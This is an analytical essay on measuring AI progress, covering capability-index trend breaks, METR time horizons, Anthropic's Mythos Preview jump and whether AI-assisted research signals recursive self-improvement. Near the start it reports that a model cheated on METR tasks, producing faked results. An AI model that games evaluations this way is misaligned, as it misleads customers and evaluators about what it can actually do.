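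Cheating makes the problem worse. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest figure presumably counts those attempts as failures and the highest as successes. Counting them as failures is safer for judging useful work, since a customer can't use a faked result, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

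New measurements are also infrequent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay results or cause METR to skip some releases. When Metavert read the data file in early October 2026, the file's last logged update was from 8 May.

The ECI can serve as a rough substitute for METR's horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted those horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the 5-point gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 should have doubled the horizon. METR's estimates imply 1.3 doublings, a difference well within the noise. Newer models are beyond the range in which METR can measure horizons reliably, so nobody can yet check whether the rule still holds for them.

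## Testing whether progress has sped up

When many releases are scored on one scale, progress can seem to speed up in three ways. A single release may jump above the trend, with later ones improving at the old pace. The pace may increase once and then stay constant. Or it may keep increasing, so that each year brings more progress than the last.

On the day of a surprisingly good release, nobody can tell whether progress has jumped once, moved to a faster steady rate, or begun to speed up continuously. Suppose an index has been rising by 12 points a year, and a new model scores 6 points above the trend, or six months ahead of schedule. If this is only a jump, later models will stay about 6 points above the old trend. If the rate has doubled, the lead will grow by another 12 points every year. If the rate keeps rising, the lead will grow by a larger amount each year.

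### Fitting a line with a break

The usual test is a form of trend fitting. The analyst keeps only the record-setting models, those that scored higher than every model before them, and plots their scores by date. The next step is to fit one straight line to all the records, and then a line that changes slope at a chosen date. The slope ratio compares the two parts:

slope ratio = rate after the break / rate before the break

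A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means the pace of progress has doubled. A line with a break always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom to follow the points. Analysts therefore use a measure of fit that penalises the extra freedom. They should also check whether the result holds when they move the break or drop individual models.

Here is an invented series with a new record every three months:

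| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 112 | 118 |

The first five models' scores rise by exactly 12 points a year, and the sixth model scores 3 points above their trend line. If the break is at month 12, scores then rise 6 points in three months, or 24 a year, so the slope ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) is 2. Moving the break earlier lengthens the later segment and lowers the ratio to 1.5 at month 9 and 1.3 at month 6. Without the sixth model, the ratio is 1 wherever the break is, so the whole apparent speed-up comes from that model.

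Suppose the next model is released at month 18 and scores 118, which is on the old line. A line through the last three models rises by 6 points in six months, so the slope ratio falls back to 1. But this model only ties the record, so an analyst who keeps only new records would leave it out. The ratio would then stay at 2 until a model on the old line set a new record. A score of 121 at month 21, for example, would lower the ratio to 0.9.

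Using only records also favours estimates that are too high by chance. If three models are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest of the three will be about 1.3 points too high on average. More frequent releases create more chances for a lucky record, so the trend can steepen slightly even if progress hasn't sped up.

### The change in 2024

The best-documented speed-up is in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set records up to December 2025, tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one that fitted best, 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

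To see how much this depended on particular models, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from the data and refitted the lines. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. The line with a break fitted better than the straight line in 90% of the samples on a measure that penalises extra parameters, and in about 80% on a stricter one. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the exact size and date of the change remain uncertain.

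The analysis can't distinguish a single change of pace from a rate that rises gradually because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it didn't test a smooth curve.

Epoch AI's September 2026 update divided the models by whether they were trained to reason at length before answering, rather than searching for a break in the trend. Such reasoning models first appeared in September 2024. The record score among them rose in a straight line by 14 points a year, while the record among the other models had risen by 6 points a year.

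On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the other line was at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older rate, so the change in 2024 seems to have been both a jump and a faster rate. The earlier analysis required the two segments to meet at the break, which would have made a jump look like a steeper slope, so part of the 15.5 points a year may reflect a jump.

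The rate does not appear to have risen again since then. From o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose by 13.4 points in eleven months, or 14.8 a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 12.5 points in ten months, or 14.9 a year. The scores are uncertain by two or three points, so this comparison could miss a change of several points a year. But the data fit a faster, steady rate better than one that keeps rising.

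### One time horizon, three doubling times

METR's time horizon grows by doubling, so a constant doubling time counts as a steady rate, even though each doubling adds more hours than the last. In January 2026, METR gave three doubling times for different periods:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
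| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of period greatly affects a forecast. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour one, a working week, takes 5.3 doublings. That is almost three years at the slowest of these rates and 16 months at the fastest.

A single speed-up in 2024 would produce shorter doubling times in the later periods, as would a rate that keeps rising, because the periods overlap. All three include the models from 2024 and 2025, but the longer periods average them with slower years.

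Fitting a line with a break avoids the overlap. Epoch AI did this with an earlier edition of METR's data and found that progress became 40% faster in October 2024. Dividing METR's longest doubling time by its shortest suggests a much larger change, a factor of 2.2. A shorter period is more up to date but contains fewer models, so the first and last have more influence on the result.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

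In April 2026, Anthropic applied the same method to its own models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It used an internal version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview Anthropic used as the break.

The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the rates behind these ratios. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. As in the invented series, the ratio is highest when the later segment is shortest, because the 67.4 figure depends on the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

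The claim in the essay's title comes from multiplying the two months between those models by the higher ratio, which gives 8.6 months of progress. But the essay also estimates a gain of about 8 points directly from Anthropic's chart, which would previously have taken about six months. Its author thinks the jump is probably an outlier.

The next system card, for Opus 4.7, reportedly measured each model's distance from a line fitted to Anthropic's records up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above:

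Mythos Preview: 5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months ahead

Opus 4.7: 1.0 / 13.6 = 0.07 years, or about one month ahead

If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Mythos Preview represents about seven months of progress in two months, because it came out two months later and was five months ahead of the line. This estimate is a better guide than the slope ratio because it doesn't depend on where the analyst puts the break in the trend.

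Anthropic also set the April chart's scale using the wrong one of its two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. It corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card, which may be why the old trend is 15.7 points a year in one card and 13.6 in the other. The mistake shouldn't affect the slope ratios, since shifting or stretching the whole scale changes both slopes by the same factor.

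Few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and the company said that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. It also said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and scored close to the old trend line. It didn't lower the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't set a record. It also doesn't show that the jump was a fluke, because Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of model. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi treats the two results together as a measure of how far the larger class is above the trend. On that reading, the Opus models kept improving at their old pace, and Anthropic's record jumped because the company added a stronger class of models.

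### One company's trend and the whole field's

The jump almost disappears on the public index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outsiders put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which was on trend. In Epoch AI's September data, the trend line was at 159.5 on 7 April, the day the model was announced. That puts the model 1.5 points above the line, or a little over a month ahead. The 90% range for a new record was then about 157 to 164.

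Two indices can disagree because they use different benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version has more coding and more multi-step tasks that a model does by itself, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. A model that improved mainly at coding would then look better on Anthropic's version than on Epoch AI's.

But that can't be the main reason. As a reader pointed out in a comment on Todd's essay, the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's own values, so both charts use the same results for Mythos Preview. The lines differ because Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier models, while the outsiders compared it with the best models from every company.

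Anthropic had been behind the field: on Epoch AI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February 2026, when the trend for the whole field was at 157.1. The rise to 161 was a gain of 6 points. Anthropic needed about 2.4 of those points to keep up with the field over the two months and 2.2 to close the gap, leaving a lead of about 1.5. Catching up sped up Anthropic's progress but not the field's. Todd adds that 161 is probably slightly too high because of the scaling mistake, and a lower score would put the model even closer to the trend.

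METR's measurements can't show whether progress has sped up either. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the scores to predict a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's lower bound of 16 hours is consistent with both this prediction and the old trend. If horizons had kept doubling every 89 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would have reached about 19 hours by 7 April.

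The 80% horizon would be a better test because METR has enough tasks of that length. The same post predicts an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, while the old trend gives less than two.

### What release dates distort

Measuring a trend requires a date for each model, and Mythos Preview has more than one. Anthropic staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners. Using the February date would put the model 7.4 points above Anthropic's old trend line instead of 5.8, because the line was lower then.

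The slope ratio would change much more. Mythos Preview was announced 61 days after Opus 4.6 was released, but Anthropic's staff had it only 19 days after that release. Dividing the same gain by 19 days instead of 61 would more than triple the later rate. That would be unfair, though, because staff presumably had Opus 4.6 before its release too. An analyst can use internal dates to study a company's research or public dates to study what customers can buy, but has to use the same kind of date for every model.

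A model that a company holds back may also be missing from the public record, as Mythos Preview is from Epoch AI's September data. Its absence hardly affects the trend, since GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 only 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. It would have mattered more if the other companies had needed six months. If a company shelves a model and later releases its successor, the public sees a pause and then a large step, even if the research advanced evenly.

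A company's newest model often isn't its best. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it admitted the model didn't match Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) also said the next version, Opus 4.8, didn't advance the company's frontier.

Smaller models can make progress seem to reverse. Claude Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line, came out on 30 June 2026 with an ECI of 155.9, three weeks after Fable 5 with 162.5. A chart connecting Anthropic's releases in order would show a fall of 6.6 points, yet Sonnet 5 was Anthropic's most capable Sonnet model, and its predecessor had scored 152.2. Plotting only models that set a new record, or plotting a separate trend for each line of models, avoids this mistake.

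### The trend since Mythos Preview

Later models give some evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress. In July 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5 and 162.1 for Claude Opus 5 on its internal version of the index. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had been on the old trend, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it. Anthropic didn't see this as a further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive. As with Epoch AI's index, scores from different editions aren't directly comparable.

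In the 45 days between the releases of Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the old rate of 13.6 points a year would have added 1.7 points. A rate 1.86 times as high would have added 3.1, and one 4.3 times as high would have added 7.2. The actual difference was 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.1 if the errors in the two scores are independent. The highest rate therefore seems unlikely to have continued, but the data are too imprecise to distinguish the other two. The comparison is also rough because the models belong to different lines.

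The public index showed no new acceleration by the end of the summer. Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has more safeguards, set a record of 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend. Opus 5 was about two points below the trend in July. No model in Epoch AI's data to 1 September beat Fable 5, so its record had stood for twelve weeks. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since o1's record lasted fifteen weeks from December 2024 without changing the longer trend.

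Several stronger models followed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and said it advanced the frontier in coding and other work. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, followed by Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 above GPT-6 Astra, but its index has changed versions too often to show whether progress sped up.

Epoch AI's trend line, which predates these models, offers a test of whether progress has sped up. It predicts a record score of 165.3 for early September (90% range 162.0 to 170.8) and 168.0 for mid-November (90% range 164.5 to 174.1). A score of 170 in November would fit the steady rate of the past two years. A score of 176 would be above the predicted range, but only the next few records would show whether it was a one-time jump or the start of a faster rate.

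## What a speed-up can show about an intelligence explosion

Even if the next few records confirm that progress has sped up again, they won't show why. Companies may have bought more chips, human researchers may have made unusually good discoveries, or AI systems may be doing enough of the research to speed it up. An intelligence explosion requires that research done by AI systems causes the speed-up and that the effect keeps growing.

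### A growth model for AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the main uncertainty as how much a machine gains by using its intelligence to make further improvements. If each gain makes the next one much harder to find, the process could die out.

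Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a growth model. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of about 700 since then. Research effort, R, combines human researchers, AI agents and the computing power for experiments. In a simple form of the model,

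growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly further gains get harder. If R stays fixed, A keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Farming and semiconductors both follow this pattern, and steady growth in either requires ever more research.

AI adds a loop, because a higher A makes models more capable and more capable models add to R. With human staff and computing power held constant, growth keeps accelerating if

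(λ/β) × (effect of capability on R) × (effect of A on capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They use "intelligence explosion" more narrowly than usual, only for the mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

They then estimate each part, using the ECI to measure capability. They set λ/β at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Their figures imply that each doubling of A adds about 4.5 ECI points. To keep growth from slowing, research effort R has to double each time A does, so each ECI point has to raise R by about 15%. They estimate the actual increase at about 9%, based on the productivity gains that engineers report. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half, and growth slows unless the company adds people or chips.

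The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon. The 9% may be too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR, where two of the economists work, describes the paper's calibration as very loose and a first draft (METR, 2026).

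Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary spurt. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the stage that AI can't improve.

### From faster scores to feedback

The argument from a series of releases to an intelligence explosion has five steps, and each can fail even if the earlier ones are sound:

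1. Benchmark scores rose faster than before.
2. The models' capability rose faster, and not just their performance on those tests.
3. AI research labour caused the faster rise.
4. The resulting models sped up research further.
5. This extra help outran the rising difficulty of new gains.

Releases can provide good evidence about scores and, if the benchmarks are varied and sound, about capability. They contain almost no information about how the developer made the model, so they can't establish anything about AI labour or its effects.

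Progress that sped up year after year wouldn't be enough to show an intelligence explosion. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the next models more capable. This loop could speed up progress even if people did all the research.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose that in two imagined worlds, training compute quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency triples. Together they multiply effective computing power by 12, which adds about 16 ECI points a year under the assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues. Progress then speeds up in both worlds, for different reasons:

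| Yearly change | Before the speed-up | More chips and human discoveries | AI research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | ×4 | ×6 | ×4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | ×3 | ×4 | ×6 |
| Effective computing power | ×12 | ×24 | ×24 |
| ECI gain | 16 points | 21 points | 21 points |

A reader who sees only the scores can't tell these worlds apart. Training compute figures would distinguish them but wouldn't show why algorithms improved. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to help explain that by publishing how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

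An experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign some research teams to work without the newest model and compare their progress with the other teams'. If AI were supplying research labour, the teams without the newest model would fall well behind. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

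Companies have begun to publish some of this information. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has also published how well its models predict text after their first stage of training, and how this has improved over time. The first two figures measure how much AI labour the company uses and the third measures how fast one part of training is improving, but none of them shows how much of the improvement comes from the AI labour.

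### The cause of the Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic attributed the speed-up in its trend at Claude Mythos Preview to advances by its human researchers. Outsiders can't verify this without the company's records, but the timing supports it. Staff had an early version of the model soon after Opus 4.6 was released, so they had presumably done much of the work with weaker AI assistants.

Todd considers four explanations. The jump may have been luck, helped by Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. The model may have learned general skills for long tasks, or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd finds luck and the larger training run most plausible, because the reported help from Opus 4.6 was too small to produce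 such a jump.

Anthropic also argued that if AI had caused the bend, the model responsible would have predated Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this reasoning backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research substantially, a stronger one should speed it up even more. The objection is sound, but it matters only if AI contributed to the bend.

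### What a fourfold productivity gain would mean

Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks whether this means that AI is as useful as having every employee think, write and hold meetings at four times the normal speed, or only that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim. For example, a researcher might make twenty charts because AI makes them quick to produce, when two would have been enough.

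Even under the first meaning, research wouldn't go four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research assumes that

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a fourfold gain in labour speed makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, which don't speed up, so

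overall speed = (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.8

The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the overall speed between 1.3 and 2.1.

Redwood Research guesses with low confidence that AI made Anthropic's staff work only about 1.55 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. But it says that informed Anthropic employees also seem to put the staff speed-up nearer 1.5 than 4.

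Redwood Research and Anthropic also disagree about how much productivity would have to rise to double the pace of progress. Anthropic said it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about a fortyfold increase. Redwood Research estimates about fivefold. If Anthropic's fourfold figure were correct in the stronger sense, progress would be close to doubling on Redwood Research's estimate but far from it on Anthropic's.

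Self-reports are weak evidence for any of these figures. In a 2025 METR trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed on some of them. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant.

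METR (2026) raised similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including to its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings behind these figures, so the ratings may contain errors.

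The share of research work that AI does is different from the speed-up it produces. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be smaller, because Claude takes time and needs supervision, or larger, because it also helps with work that people lead. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a larger role for AI doesn't by itself show a sustained process in which each improvement helps produce the next.

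According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads, which seems unlikely.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic plans stronger security and monitoring for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. But thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated the overall speed-up at 1.5 times or more in that card, and at about 1.7 times in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

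The most informative evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. The researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI spending, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Their estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer internal models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

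METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is less than a doubling, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule one out.

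The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Some of the acceleration may therefore be specific to Anthropic, as it was with Mythos Preview. The tasks in Anthropic's index are also easy to check, so progress on messier work may be slower.

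In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

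Readers can't check the argument for the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the evidence would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate Anthropic analysis, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

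A company's agreement isn't independent confirmation, but METR had the kinds of data that can distinguish the two imagined worlds, and it ruled out the simplest explanation other than AI labour. It is now more likely than not that AI is noticeably speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

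A year of progress at twice the pace doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. In the growth model, a single rise in research effort speeds up progress for a while, and then the rising difficulty brings growth back towards its old rate. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in this conclusion.

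### Amodei and Naam

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI's abilities have risen smoothly for years, regardless of the public mood, and that AI now helps produce the next increase. In a passage from January 2026 that Lockwood quotes, he described this loop as "gathering steam month by month". He thought AI might be only one or two years away from building its successor autonomously.

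Amodei's main evidence is the change in how AI companies work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same change inside the company, from people copying short snippets out of a chatbot to agents writing entire files. In September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and called for companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

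Code is an input to research, so the amount of code can grow much more than progress does. Amodei also runs a company that benefits if people believe its products are powerful, though calling for a slowdown is not an obvious way to sell them. METR's findings are better evidence that the loop exists than the coding figures are.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, agrees that AI already makes researchers more productive and expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress and superhuman performance in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics, but no runaway growth without a conceptual breakthrough.

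Much of Naam's case comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. Naam estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI that its 80% horizon on METR's tasks should be about four hours, 16 times as long. He also points out that Anthropic's chart of Claude's work shows no research tasks completed autonomously.

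These are good reasons to doubt that benchmark horizons carry over to real research. But benchmark tasks and research tasks differ, as Naam acknowledges, and researchers may give better models harder tasks, which would hide improvement. The records also end in July. OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher rose steeply late that month, and Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

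Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes two other arguments from Naam. The first is that there has been no visible acceleration. The second is that returns diminish, so each gain should produce less of a speed-up than the last while requiring exponentially more money and computing power. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view with an economic model in which ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR's report has weakened the first argument, at least for Anthropic, but doesn't rebut the second.

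Amodei and Naam could both be right about the present, because a feedback loop can be real and growing without being strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that this is the case. But they estimate that the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, while Naam estimates 5 to 10 times. These estimates differ too much for anyone to say with confidence when AI will cross the threshold, or whether it will.

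### Why one benchmark can't settle the question

The 31-point gain on ARC-AGI-2 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 doesn't show that a take-off had started. It doesn't establish that capability across the field was rising faster, since Opus 4.6 was still below the field's trend on the ECI. Even a gain that did establish this wouldn't show whether people or AI made the discoveries behind it.

The flat score on SWE-bench Verified does not rule out a feedback loop. Many of the benchmark's unsolved issues were faulty, so a model could become a better research assistant without solving more of them. The flat result also falls within the period when, according to METR, Anthropic's progress had sped up.

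A regression is similarly weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. The apparent loss on MCP-Atlas disappeared after re-scoring, and even a real loss may have nothing to do with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research depends only on the narrow abilities, so a model could give worse emotional support than its predecessor and still speed up that research. For the same reason, AI research could accelerate without similar gains in other work.

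If successive models became more capable but the pace of research stayed the same, after allowing for changes in staff and computing power, that would be better evidence against a strong loop.

### Why an early loop may leave little trace

A weak feedback loop has a small effect on scores. If AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast, a trend of 14 ECI points a year becomes 16.8, which adds 0.7 points after three months and 2.8 after a year. Epoch AI's 90% range for the record score in mid-November 2026 is almost 10 points wide, so a speed-up of this size could go unnoticed in the scores for a year.

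The effect also takes time to show up in public models. Researchers use a new model to develop methods, the company uses those methods to train another model, and it may then wait months to release that model. Three of the models METR used for its estimate were unreleased. thezvi argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still see a single step at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress.

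Finally, AI labour can offset a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose a chip shortage cuts the yearly growth in training compute from 4 times to 2 in the imagined world where AI labour doubles the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3 times to 6. Effective computing power still grows 12-fold a year, and the index still rises by 16 points a year, as it did before AI began to help.
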